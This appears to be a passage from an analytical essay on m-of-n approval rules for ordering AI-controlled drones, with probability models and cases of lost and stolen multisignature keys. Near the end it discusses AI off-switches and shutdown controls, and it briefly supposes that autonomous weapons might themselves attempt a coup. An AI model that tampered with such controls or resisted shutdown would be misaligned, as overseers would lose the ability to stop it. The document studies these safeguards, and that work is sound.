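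Changing the threshold would not prevent blockage after the strike, because nobody would be left to approve an order. Even if any one official could approve an order alone, the chance of blockage would be at least 2 percent. If three of the five officials instead worked outside the capital and survived, the 3-of-5 rule would still work whenever all three could be reached, and the overall chance of blockage would fall from 2.8 to 1.4 percent.

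### What extra members cure

Adding members is the usual remedy for unreliable parts, and it works well when faults are independent. The table compares majority rules at three committee sizes, with c and u unchanged. The faction has three members at every size in the third column, while in the fourth it always holds a majority of the seats, much as a governing party would.

| Quorum | Wrongful, independent faults | Wrongful, faction of three | Wrongful, faction with a majority | Blocked, independent faults | Blocked, with the strike |
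|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.0012 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.0086 | 0.028 |
| 4-of-7 | 0.0002 | 0.0020 | 0.010 | 0.0027 | 0.023 |
| 5-of-9 | 0.00003 | 0.0004 | 0.010 | 0.0009 | 0.021 |

Increasing the number of officials from five to nine cuts the risk from independent corruption by a factor of 35 and the risk from independent absences by a factor of almost ten. It also weakens a faction of three. But it gives little protection against a party that controls the appointments, or against an attack on the room where all nine are sitting. The money for a sixth or seventh approver would therefore be better spent on someone who works in another city and was appointed by someone else.

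Adding a sixth official to a 3-of-5 rule reduces one risk but increases the other. A wrongful order becomes about twice as likely if the threshold stays at three, and a blocked order becomes about twice as likely if it rises to four. Reducing both risks requires a seventh official. *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, which studies how to combine keys that owners may lose and thieves may steal, also finds that the probability of failure falls exponentially as keys are added but depends strongly on whether the number of keys is odd or even.

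New members also give an attacker more people to approach. Brandão and colleagues warn that a threshold scheme with a larger attack surface can be easier to break than a conventional one, particularly if it tolerates few compromised parts. With c at 0.05, the chance that at least two of eight approvers are corrupt is 5.7 percent, so a 2-of-8 quorum would be slightly easier to subvert than one trusted official, at 5 percent.

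A plain count of approvers also ignores differences between them. Frank and colleagues calculated that, under majority rule, nine servers with an 8 percent failure rate are as dependable as three with a 1 percent rate. In a group of seven servers with an 8 percent rate, replacing three with 1 percent servers raised safety only from 99.88 to 99.98 percent, because the protocol might store data on the four less reliable machines alone. Requiring every quorum to include a reliable machine raised the durability of the data to 99.994 percent. A government could similarly require that one particular official, or one official from each branch, be among the approvers, although it would then take fewer people to block an order.

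*Asynchronous Authentication* (Mouallem and Eyal, 2023) studies a more general version of this problem, in which a system must recognise a rightful user from passwords, keys and other credentials. For example, a rule that requires two keys withstands the theft of the first key, while a rule that requires only the first key withstands the loss of the second. The paper proves that, unless two rules of this kind are equivalent or trivial, each succeeds in some situation where the other fails. So no rule is best for all probabilities of loss and theft, and the best rule for a given set of probabilities need not be an m-of-n quorum.

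Their algorithm searches for a nearly optimal rule by covering the most likely situations first. Its results showed that adding a few easily lost passwords to a wallet's well-kept keys could cut the chance of failure by orders of magnitude. A password kept only in memory is easy to forget but hard to steal, so whoever has it is probably the owner. A judge who is often unreachable but almost impossible to corrupt might be useful in the same way, if the rule let the judge's approval replace two others but never required it.

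### A model from Bitcoin

Bitcoin owners can lock their coins so that spending them takes m of n keys. A high threshold makes theft harder but can lock out an owner who has lost a few keys. Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, looked for the threshold that best balances these two risks.

They describe the threshold as a fraction, τ = m/n. The owner can produce enough signatures with probability p, a thief can do so with probability q, and the coins are worth V. An owner who cannot produce enough signatures loses V, whether or not a thief can. If both can, a coin flip decides who keeps the money, so the expected loss is V/2. Overall, the expected loss is

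(V/2) × p × q + V × (1 − p).

Ray and Saraswathi then assume that p = 1 − aτ²/2 and q = 1 − bτ²/2. The parameters a and b control how quickly a higher threshold shuts out the owner and the thief. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the best threshold:

τ* = √((b − a) / ab).

The paper's appendix has an extra 2 in the denominator, which is a misprint. In the paper's example, a is 1 and b is 2.5, so τ* is about 0.77, which for five keys is closest to 4-of-5. The owner can then reach the coins 70 percent of the time and a thief can reach them 25 percent of the time. Those odds would be unacceptable for a real wallet, so the example is meant only to show the shape of the curve.

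Ray and Saraswathi reach the counterintuitive conclusion that locking the keys in a safe should lead the owner to choose a higher threshold, because the lower risk of theft makes a high threshold "cheaper". The binomial model gives the opposite answer. If c falls from 0.05 to 0.02, the cost ratio needed to justify a fourth approval rises from 65 to about 950, because three corrupt approvers become so rare that guarding against them is hardly worth the extra blockages. The results differ because Ray and Saraswathi represent better security as a larger b, which makes each increase in the threshold more effective against the thief. The binomial version seems more natural for a quorum of officials. Both models imply that approvers who are easier to reach justify a higher threshold.

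Ray and Saraswathi also let the threshold change over time. In one example, access to a company's coins requires two of its three top executives at first, any one of them after a year, and only the chairman after five years, in case all three die in a plane crash. If the owner's and the thief's chances of access both decay, the best threshold always falls from one stage to the next. If the thief's chances grow instead, the threshold should fall when that growth is slower than the owner's decay and rise when it is faster.

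A government at war could be in either situation, because approvers die or drop off the network, which favours a lower threshold, while an enemy or a group of plotters collects stolen keys, which favours a higher one. Letting the threshold fall automatically lowers the effective threshold, as the defence minister's ten-minute fallback would.

Several of the paper's assumptions suit governments poorly. It assigns the same loss, V, to theft and lockout, which is reasonable for coins that are gone either way, but a coup is worse than a delayed patrol. The paper's model also treats 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as the same rule because both have a τ of two-thirds. Under the binomial model, 4-of-6 is about 84 times less likely than 2-of-3 to permit a wrongful order and a little over half as likely to block a rightful one. Finally, the paper assumes that the owner's access and the thief's access are independent.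 An owner may still be able to use a key that a thief has stolen, but when an official joins a coup, the plotters gain an approver and the government quite possibly loses one.

### Honest mistakes

Honest approvers can also approve bad commands by mistake. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) model committees whose members all want the same thing but sometimes reject a good proposal or approve a bad one. The committee acts if at least k of its n members approve, and Sah and Stiglitz ask which k is best.

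In this model, the best number of approvals depends on β, which is the ratio of bad proposals to good ones times the ratio of the loss from accepting a bad proposal to the gain from accepting a good one. If β is 1 and members make both kinds of mistake equally often, a simple majority is best. A higher β calls for more approvals. For example, if one proposed order in a thousand is unlawful and carrying it out would do a thousand times as much harm as blocking a lawful order, β is about 1. If it would do a hundred thousand times as much harm, β is about 100. This supports asking for more approvals for a change in strategic objectives than for a routine patrol, even if the approvers are equally honest in both cases.

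The best threshold rises with the size of the committee, but always by less than the number of members added. Under Sah's later formula, with c at 0.05 and u at 0.10, each extra member should raise the threshold by about 0.44. The increase is slightly less than half because absences are more common than corruption. Sah and Stiglitz also find that if each member's time is expensive, the committee should be smaller and need fewer approvals.

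They compare committees with hierarchies, in which each level reviews only what the level below has approved. A hierarchy needs everyone's approval, like a unanimous committee, but it saves effort because one rejection ends the review. It is slower, however, because the reviews happen one after another, while committee members can work at the same time. For an urgent order, a command quorum would therefore do better to send it to all the approvers at once than to pass it up a chain.

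The committee model assumes that members are equally able, make mistakes independently and share only their yes or no votes. Suppose a forged intelligence report has a 20 percent chance of fooling any official who reads it. If five officials judged it independently, at least three would be fooled 5.8 percent of the time. If they all relied on the same analyst's briefing, all five would be fooled 20 percent of the time, so giving them separate advisers could reduce the risk more than giving them separate keys.

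### When a higher threshold weakens something else

Brandão and colleagues warn against assuming that a higher threshold directly means higher security. In one of their examples, the number of compromised computers a scheme can tolerate depends on the property being protected. Three computers each hold a share of a signing key, and all three must take part to produce a signature. The key stays secret even if any two are compromised, but the computers cannot sign if even one stops responding, and a single faulty share can spoil the signature unless something checks the result.

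The kind of attack matters as well as the number of compromised parts. For example, stopping one computer from responding may be harder than secretly reading the memory of two. Brandão and colleagues therefore ask designers to state what kind of attack they expect, and whether the parts share a common weakness, fail independently or can be attacked one after another.

Command quorums have a similar problem with secrecy. A computer can sometimes help sign a message after seeing only a share of it, but a minister can't responsibly approve an order without reading it. If every approver receives the plan for a surprise operation, one corrupt approver is enough to reveal it, so adding approvers can make the operation more dangerous to carry out even as it makes the authorization safer. With c at 0.05, the chance that at least one approver is corrupt is 23 percent for five approvers and 37 percent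 for nine.

### Inputs nobody can measure

A government can measure some of the inputs. For example, it can estimate u by calling its approvers at random times and recording who answers before the deadline. If approvers answer all 60 of 60 such calls in time, the true miss rate is probably below 5 percent. The estimate holds only for conditions like those of the test, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

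The probability of corruption is much harder to estimate. A drill with an obviously unlawful order would reveal approvers who sign without reading, but a conspirator would know to refuse it. Records of past coups are a poor guide because the approvers, the technology and the rewards have changed. No one can observe how often a future faction would capture three seats or a future strike would hit five officials at once.

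We can still bound the worst case. If each of five approvers is corrupt with probability 0.05, the average number of corrupt approvers is 0.25, however closely their loyalties are linked. The chance of three or more can't exceed 0.25 / 3, or 8.3 percent, because a higher chance would push the average above 0.25. It reaches that limit if corruption always comes in groups of exactly three. The independent model gave 0.12 percent, so not knowing the correlation is enough to leave a seventyfold range. At the upper end, the quorum is less safe than a single trusted official, who has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt.

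The cost ratio is a political judgment that leaders may be unwilling to state. A designer can instead show them the range of cost ratios that each rule implies. The next table gives this range for 3-of-5, assuming independent faults and one urgent request per period. Below the range, a lower threshold is better, and above it, a higher one is.

| Chance an approver is corrupt | 10 percent unavailable | 30 percent unavailable |
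|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.2 to 950 | 35 to 4,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 to 65 | 6.2 to 270 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 to 9 | 1.8 to 38 |

If the leaders settle on a ratio of 20, the 3-of-5 rule is best in four of the six cases. When approvers are loyal but often unreachable (0.02 and 30 percent), 2-of-5 would be better, and the expected loss under 3-of-5 is about one and a half times the minimum. When they are less loyal but reachable (0.10 and 10 percent), 4-of-5 would be better, and the expected loss under 3-of-5 is about twice the minimum. A designer who can't tell which case applies might reasonably accept the extra loss and put the remaining effort into separating the approvers' offices, networks and patrons.

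## Different thresholds for starting and for stopping

The quorums described so far use one threshold for everything, so calling off an attack takes as many approvals as ordering one. In the 3-of-5 example, the three plotters who sent the drones to parliament could also prevent their recall. A government could instead require many approvals to start an action and only a few to stop it.

The case for different thresholds is that some mistakes are much easier to correct than others. Nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building, but if an official halts a coastal patrol because of a false alarm, the patrol can usually resume an hour later with little lost. It seems sensible to make the permanent mistake harder to commit than the temporary one.

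### Counting objections

An order runs only if at least m of the n approvers approve it and fewer than s object, where m is the start threshold, as before, and s is the stop threshold. Corrupt members can prevent an order from running by objecting, which takes s of them, or by withholding approval, which takes a blocking group of n − m + 1. They therefore need only min(s, n − m + 1) members.

With seven approvers and a start threshold of five, the blocking group is three, since any three members can keep an order from starting by withholding approval. If s is 1, a single corrupt member can stop any order. Setting s to 3 adds nothing before an order starts, because three members can already block it. The stop threshold matters once the order is running, when withholding approval no longer has any effect and members must act to stop it.

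Objecting is different from failing to approve. Under a 7-of-7 rule, one dead official blocks every order. Under a 5-of-7 rule with s = 1, an order can still run when two officials are dead, but any living official can stop it by objecting. If every honest member objects to a wrongful order, the plotters need at least m or n − s + 1 seats, whichever is larger, to push it through.

| Stop threshold (n = 7, m = 5) | Corrupt members who can prevent an order | Chance that at least this many are corrupt | Corrupt members needed to pass a wrongful order if all honest members object |
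|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.4% | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.4% | 5 |

The percentages assume that each approver has an independent 5 percent chance of being corrupt. The last column also assumes that honest members hear about the order in time. Nobody asked two of the officials about parliament, and they did not hear in time. For the assumption to hold, the software would have to send every order to all seven members and give them time to object.

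Some actions leave no time to intervene. Burak Oktenli, in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that if a machine finishes an action before its supervisor can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority. A right to stop is useless against a strike that takes three seconds, so only the threshold for starting can provide protection.

### The price of a lone veto

The chance that five or more of the seven approvers are corrupt is about 6 in a million if their loyalties are independent. Letting any one member stop an order would remove nearly all of that risk, but it would raise the chance that corrupt members can prevent a rightful order from 0.4 percent to 30 percent. With one urgent order per term, a wrongful order would have to be about 50,000 times as harmful as the loss of a rightful one to justify this single-member veto.

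If there is also a 1 percent chance that one faction controls five of the seats, the ratio falls to about 30, because the two members outside the faction can stop an order that had met the start threshold. The case for a lone veto therefore depends almost entirely on the risk that a faction captures a majority.

This calculation assumes that a corrupt member always uses the veto and that the veto permanently cancels the order. Whether the second assumption holds depends on who can restart a halted order.

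### Restarting

If restarting takes r approvals from n members, n − r + 1 members can keep an order halted by refusing to approve a restart. With seven members, three can do this if r is 5, two if r is 6, and one if r is 7. The restart threshold therefore determines whether a lone objector can block an order permanently or only delay it.

A low restart threshold is also dangerous. Suppose three plotters forge an intelligence report and persuade two honest officials to join them in approving an attack. The two officials discover the forgery and halt the attack. If three approvals are enough to restart it, the plotters can do so on their own. The restart threshold should therefore be at least as high as the start threshold, and a restart should require new approvals, since the situation may have changed during the halt.

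With s at 1 and r at 5, a saboteur could halt the order again as soon as it restarts. The rule could prevent this by giving each member only one solo halt per order, or by requiring three objections to stop an order that has already been halted and restarted.

The person who called the halt shouldn't have sole power to lift it, because that person might die or demand something in return. A forum post, *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, presents such leverage as an advantage, since developers, board members and political leaders with kill switches could each threaten to shut down a company's AI unless it met safety criteria. But someone could use the same threat to demand money or a cabinet post.

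### When the halt is the attack

Contrary to the assumption so far, halting a system is often unsafe. A halt can cause permanent harm even if the system can be restarted. If an official stops an air-defence system as enemy missiles approach and restarts it ten minutes later, the missiles may already have destroyed a city.

Stopping can also help a coup. If loyal drones are guarding parliament and any one of seven officials can freeze them, plotters can remove the guard by recruiting just one official or stealing one key, even though starting the drones requires five officials.

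A halt can also take time to undo, especially if it involves hardware. *Safing US Nuclear Missiles* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015) cites a 1994 US Strategic Command estimate that changing the alert status of 580 American land-based missiles would take about four days, and an Air Force history reporting that crews took 450 off alert in no more than two days in 1991. A software pause would be faster to lift, but a drone that has landed and shut down would still have to take off again.

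One reply is to limit the right to stop a command by type of action. Any one official might halt a strike or a move into the capital, while halting air defence would require three officials. Oktenli similarly wants a machine's freedom to depend on what its action could harm. The machine could reposition itself or collect sensor data on its own, but a person would have to approve a strike near protected civilian infrastructure.

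Plotters would then try to get their order into the category that is hardest to stop, for example by describing the encirclement of parliament as defence of the capital. Categories based on facts the machine can check, such as its location, are harder to abuse than categories based on the stated purpose. But even air defence can be abused, since a battery that protects a city can also shoot down an opposition leader's plane.

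Forethought raises the more drastic possibility of banning the use of fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, which would leave the human army to deal with any human insurrection. A malicious halt during a coup would then matter less, because the government would not be relying on those weapons to stop the plotters.

### Halts that expire

Another reply is to make halts temporary and require more people to prolong them. Suppose each member of the group of seven may halt an order once, for ten minutes, and three members together may prolong the halt indefinitely. One saboteur can then delay the order by ten minutes, and two can delay it by twenty. Three could stop the order for good, but they could already block it by withholding approval.

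But expiry also limits honest objectors. If a faction controls five seats, the other two members can delay its order for only twenty minutes, even though the main reason for giving them a veto was to guard against a captured majority. To be effective, the halt would have to last long enough for someone outside the quorum, such as a court with a veto, to act. A judge might need a day, but a halt that long would give saboteurs far more power.

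Some blockchains already combine a low threshold for pausing with a higher one for resuming. ZKsync, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, adopted governance rules in 2024 that let three of the twelve members of a security council freeze the network for 12 hours. It took nine members to end the freeze early or to impose a seven-day freeze. Three corrupt members could therefore delay users by half a day. That is tolerable for most payments, since the money stays where it is, but if an air-defence system froze for half a day, whatever it protects might be destroyed in that time.

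What happens when a halt runs out also matters. Blair (2015), a researcher at Princeton who had served on a missile launch crew, quotes a 1962 manual for the American Minuteman nuclear missile. The manual describes an alarm that meant about half the conditions for a launch had been satisfied, so one more error or malfunction could start the countdown. Calibrating the missile would prevent an accidental launch for only about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair writes, the crews' remaining option was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope it would fall in and crush the missile.

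Oktenli's proposal has the opposite default when time runs out. Before a high-stakes action, the machine holds for a fixed period and aborts if authorization hasn't arrived. This suits a strike on a target that will still be there tomorrow, but not missile defence, where aborting an interception lets the missile through. A sensible rule might cancel a halted strike when time runs out but let halted air defence resume.

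### Launch votes and inhibit commands

The most prominent military example of separate start and stop commands is closer to the opposite of what the proposals for an easy stop recommend. Two-person crews in underground control centres operate the Minuteman missiles, and each of the five centres in a squadron can command all fifty of the squadron's missiles. In the Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese explains that a launch takes votes from two separate crews. At a centre described in the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, the launch switches were 12 feet apart so that one officer could not turn both keys.

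A launch from the ground centres therefore takes at least four people. One officer who refuses to turn a key can stop their crew's vote, but blocking the launch would take refusals in four of the five crews. Even that might not be enough, because an airborne command centre can also launch the missiles.

A crew can also try to inhibit a launch, but Wiese reports that several other centres acting together can override it. So the stop threshold is not one, even though a nuclear launch is about as irreversible as an act can be. (Wiese does not give the number of centres needed for an override.)

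This is probably because the president, not the crews, decides whether to launch. According to Blair, the crews had everything they needed to unlock the missiles before 1977, because the code was set to eight zeros. From 1977, they needed a code that arrived with the launch order. With that safeguard, a lone crew that inhibits a launch is more likely to be obstructing the president's order than preventing a rogue launch.

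Members of an AI command quorum, unlike people who carry out orders, are supposed to judge the order itself. An attorney general who objects to an attack because she thinks it is illegal is doing her job, while a technician who relays an approved order has a weaker claim to a veto. The Minuteman rules therefore show that giving stop rights to people who carry out orders can be dangerous, but they provide little evidence against giving those rights to approvers.

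### Off-switches in proposals for AI

The remote off-switch that Forethought proposes is hard-coded so that it works even if the neural network has not learned to obey it. It is meant for an emergency in which the weapons themselves attempt a coup, when it helps if one person can act quickly. But an invader would also want to capture the switch, and Forethought does not say how many people should be able to use it or who could turn the weapons back on. Giving each of seven officials a switch for a seventh of the fleet would limit what a single traitor could do, but it would also mean that one honest official could shut down only a seventh of the fleet during a coup.

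Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, favours a stop threshold of one for models used in companies. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) compares an advanced model to a powerful employee who could make mistakes or be compromised, and argues that an authorized person should always be able to pause or shut it down mid-task. The controls must be outside the model so that it can't tamper with them. Nadella also advises against depending on any one model for an important outcome, and a wrongful halt would do less harm if another model could take over. Most companies can go an hour without an AI agent, so the argument for letting one person stop a model is stronger there than in air defence.

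Microsoft's draft code of conduct puts the duty on the model instead. According to THE Journal's September 2026 report, the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft intends the draft to guide model development in 2027 and beyond, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. A model that accepts shutdown makes any stop rule easier to enforce, but it will also accept a malicious shutdown from anyone with the authority to order it.

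Even an AI system that obeys commands may have no single off switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so companies are building layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off their resources. If different people control those layers, each of them may be able to halt the system alone, whatever stop threshold the rules set.

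A vendor could be one of those people. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* argues that the government must have the authority to stop mission-critical AI, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one, and keep essential operations going if its relationship with the vendor fails. Returning to an earlier version could sometimes replace a halt. If officials distrusted a new update to an air-defence system, they could go back to last month's software and keep the system running.

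## Lost and stolen keys in systems that already use thresholds

Organisations have used m-of-n rules for years to guard money, election results and part of the internet's address system. In the probability models, much depends on whether approvers fail independently. The failures of these systems show some of the ways approvers fail together.

### How software enforces the rule

In a multisignature scheme, each approver has their own private key. The approver's device uses the key to compute a signature, a number that depends on both the key and the exact text of the order. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Under the 3-of-5 rule, each drone would store the five officials' public keys and act on an order that carries valid signatures from any three of the officials.

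Secret sharing starts with a single key and splits it. As Brandão and colleagues explain, a threshold number of shares is enough to rebuild the key, while a smaller number is not. The best-known method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a curve. For a 2-of-3 rule the curve is a straight line, and the key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the key is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 4x. The three officials receive the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7. One official alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. A 3-of-5 rule uses a parabola, which takes three points to fix, and in general the curve is a polynomial of degree m − 1. (Real systems work with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share gives no hint at all.)

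Rebuilding the key briefly puts all of it on one computer, and whoever controls that computer can then sign without the officials. Threshold signatures avoid this because no device ever holds the whole key. Each device computes a share of the signature from its share of the key, and the signature shares are combined into one signature.

Multisignatures probably suit a command quorum better than threshold signatures, because they show who approved an order and threshold signatures usually don't. But which machine counts the approvals matters more. If the drones check three signatures themselves, a thief needs three keys to forge an order. If a server at headquarters counts the approvals and then sends the drones an order under its own key, the effective threshold is one, because the drones will obey anyone who controls the server.

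### Keys that went missing

The International Association for Cryptologic Research used a 3-of-3 rule in its 2025 online election, so decrypting the result required the key parts held by all three trustees. One trustee lost their part. The association's announcement, which Gutmann (2025) reposted in *When your security is too secure*, called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and declared the result impossible to recover.

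The association voided the election and began a new one on 21 November with the same candidates. It also adopted a 2-of-3 rule and clearer written procedures for trustees, according to Turner in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. The trustee who had lost the key resigned.

heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much bigger risk than locking themselves out. Even a small chance of loss makes that hard to justify. If each trustee has a 2 percent chance of losing a key during an election, a 3-of-3 rule fails 5.9 percent of the time and a 2-of-3 rule fails 0.12 percent of the time.

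The old rule, though, was meant to stop any two trustees from reading individual votes together. A reader commenting on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) asked whether the new rule allows this, and it does. Another reader suggested 3-of-5, but 3-of-4 would be enough to stop two colluders and survive one lost key, though it would need one more volunteer.

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, runs a quorum with more slack. The domain name system translates names into computers' numeric addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that a computer can detect a forged answer. The chain of signatures starts with a root key, which ICANN keeps in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. Staff and outside volunteers normally meet at one of the sites every three months to sign the next quarter's working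 keys with the root key. Each site has seven volunteers called crypto officers, who hold the keys to deposit boxes containing smart cards. A signing ceremony requires cards from three of these officers. Seven other volunteers hold parts of a backup, which any five of them can help to restore.

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, staff found they couldn't open one of the safes. The threshold didn't help because every officer depended on the same lock. A locksmith drilled the safe open, and the ceremony took place on 16 February, four days late. The delay did no harm, since the signatures already prepared lasted until the end of March. But a thief could also drill a safe open, so the guards and cameras at the site matter as much as the 3-of-7 rule.

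Two months later the pandemic kept the officers at home. ICANN moved the April ceremony from Virginia to a site in California that staff could reach without flying. The officers sent in the keys to their deposit boxes and watched by video while staff used the cards for them. Staff also signed nine months' worth of working keys instead of three, so nobody would have to meet again until early 2021.

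This kept the system running by weakening the quorum. For one day ICANN's own employees had everything they needed to use the root key, and an officer could object over the video link but couldn't withhold a card. Signing so far ahead also made it harder to withdraw a working key if one leaked. ICANN could sign ahead because it knows months in advance what it will have to sign. A government could stockpile signed orders only for situations it can foresee, and it doesn't know months in advance where an enemy fleet will land.

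Owners of wallets made by Parity, a British software company, lost their money even though they all still had their keys. Parity supplied multisignature wallets for Ethereum, and the owners of each wallet chose their own m and n. Hundreds of these wallets relied on one shared program on the blockchain to apply their rules. On 6 November 2017 an outsider disabled that program, by accident according to the outsider. Parity counted 587 frozen wallets containing 513,774 ether, then worth about $150 million. Under the rules of a 2-of-3 wallet, two owners had to refuse a payment to block it, but disabling the shared program allowed one outsider to block every payment.

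Parity had released the shared program in July 2017 as part of a repair, after thieves stole about $30 million from wallets running an earlier version. After the freeze, a poll of ether holders in April 2018 went narrowly against changing Ethereum to restore the funds, and developers never made the change. A government, by contrast, could reinstall the software on its drones, but it would have to land them first.

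### Keys that were never separate

Ronin, a network built for the video game *Axie Infinity*, required five of nine keys to move players' money. In March 2022 thieves obtained five keys and took roughly $620 million. Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of the nine computers that held the keys. Another belonged to a separate organisation, the Axie DAO, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021. According to Sky Mavis, the arrangement ended that December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Anyone who broke into Sky Mavis could therefore reach five keys and meet the threshold without breaking into any other organisation.

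That permission substantially raised the risk of theft. If thieves have an independent 5 percent chance of getting each key, they get five or more of the nine about once in 30,000 terms. If they instead have a 5 percent chance of getting all four of Sky Mavis's keys together, and still need one of the other five, the risk is about 1 in 90. The leftover permission removes the need for that fifth key, which raises the risk to 1 in 20.

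This suggests that in any quorum, no single owner, building or supplier should control either m approvals or a blocking group. Under a 5-of-9 rule, each takes five keys, so Sky Mavis met this condition with its own four keys until it borrowed a fifth. It discovered the theft six days later, after a user had trouble making a withdrawal.

Harmony, another blockchain company, used a 2-of-5 rule for a similar store of money. According to *Polymarket users' funds stolen, again*, an entry in Web3 Is Going Just Great's log of cryptocurrency failures, thieves obtained enough of Harmony's keys in June 2022 to take about $100 million, and the FBI later attributed the theft to North Korean groups. Harmony said that it had encrypted the keys twice and that no single machine could read multiple keys. But the company stored all the keys itself, so the 2-of-5 rule protected the money mainly against Harmony's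 own staff.

Both companies responded by raising the threshold, while the cryptologists had lowered theirs.

| System | Rule before | Rule after | Keys needed to misuse it | Missing keys it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptologists' election | 3-of-3 | 2-of-3 | 3, then 2 | 0, then 1 |
| Harmony | 2-of-5 | 4-of-5 | 2, then 4 | 3, then 1 |
| Ronin | 5-of-9 | 8-of-9 | 5, then 8 | 4, then 1 |

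Each organisation changed its rule to prevent the kind of failure it had just suffered, and all three ended up with a rule that works with one key missing but not two. Ronin's new rule also allowed Sky Mavis to block payments alone, because it held four of the nine keys and withholding any two was now enough. The plan to recruit more outside key holders addressed the original failure more directly.

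A higher threshold would probably not have prevented the theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. In February 2025, thieves stole ether worth almost $1.5 billion by deceiving the people who approved the exchange's transfers (McGrath, 2025, *Bybit just suffered the biggest attack in crypto history*). According to Yellow's *Biggest Crypto Exploits Of 2025–2026*, three of six signers approved the transaction without noticing a problem. The attackers had altered the interface that all three relied on, which came from an outside supplier, Safe. A 6-of-6 rule would have added three signers who saw the same false information. Bybit's chief executive said the exchange could cover the loss, and Safe rebuilt its systems and replaced its credentials.

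Honest officials could be deceived in the same way. The minister, the chief of staff and the commander might each read "patrol the southern coast" on a screen while their devices sign an order to surround parliament. To prevent this, at least some approvers would need to read the exact text on equipment from a different supplier before signing, which takes time.

*Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers who had compromised employees' computers used an internal signing service at Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, to start a record theft of $6.34 billion. Binance's first notice, *Security Incident Update*, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. It isn't clear whether an m-of-n rule applied to the withdrawals. If one did, the attackers moved the money without taking the keys, much as someone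 who controlled the server at headquarters could command the drones.

Binance also lost time in stopping the theft. Almost $400 million had left when the company began to investigate, and then another $1.4 billion in bitcoin followed. Greig reports that staff had to work out on the spot how to revoke access and authorizations. Binance and other companies later froze about $2.85 billion. To avoid such a delay, a command quorum needs a rehearsed way to cancel a stolen key. It also needs a rule about who may do so, because anyone who can cancel a blocking group's keys can stop every order. (Binance has since replaced the compromised devices and credentials and tightened the controls on its wallet service.)

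The exchange had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts during the year. Even a small chance of success per attempt adds up over many attempts. If each had a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 58 would succeed would be 44 percent. So a designer's assumption of a 5 percent chance of a stolen key per term may be much too low for an official whom a foreign intelligence service is targeting.

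Attackers can also target an emergency body. In April 2026 a thief took over the administrative powers of the Security Council at Drift, a trading platform, and stole about $280 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* reports that the security firm Blockaid traced two of the four largest thefts in the first half of the year to attackers who deceived holders of multisignature keys.

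An attacker can also buy the votes. One acquired most of the voting tokens of Term Finance, a lending service, voted to take control of its vaults and took about $8.5 million, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great. The service had a mandatory delay and a veto procedure, but neither took effect, and it had not explained why. A president who appoints all five approvers has much the same control, even though ministers' seats aren't for sale as the tokens were.

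Shared ownership can help defenders, too. Cronos is a blockchain with few validators, many of them controlled by the exchange Crypto.com. It stopped for almost a day after an attacker borrowed about $120 million against nearly worthless collateral. The attacker got only about $9 million out. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great, the small number of validators made the halt relatively easy.

### A flaw in every key at once

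Approvers with different employers and offices may still use the same equipment. Fortune (2026) reports that thieves took about $116 million from bitcoin owners in 2026 after finding a flaw in Coldcard devices, which generate and store keys. The maker urged anyone who had created a wallet on a Coldcard to move their money. Separately, owners of more than 300 Ledger wallets lost at least $86 million, and Ledger traced the devices to a single reseller that appeared to have sold tampered hardware.

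These thefts affected wallet owners in general, not a particular quorum, but they show why five officials shouldn't all buy the same device from the same shop. Under a 3-of-5 rule, no maker should supply more than two of the officials, so the government needs at least three makers. One faulty product then can't lock the government out either, because blocking an order also takes three officials.

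A flaw in the signature algorithm would be worse. Forging a signature normally requires solving a hard mathematical problem. Someone who found an easy way to solve it could forge as many approvals as the rule requires, without stealing a key or fooling an official. If every approver used the same algorithm, a 9-of-9 rule would then be no safer than a 1-of-9 rule.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms or say whether they include signature algorithms. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies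 are moving their own systems to these standards and aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

An algorithm designed to resist quantum computers can still be vulnerable to other attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack, found with the help of an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature scheme. The finding did not affect any system in use.

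A command quorum could have every approver sign each order twice, using two algorithms that rest on different mathematics. The drones would reject an order unless both signatures were valid, so a forger would have to break both algorithms. However, a bug in either one could block every order.

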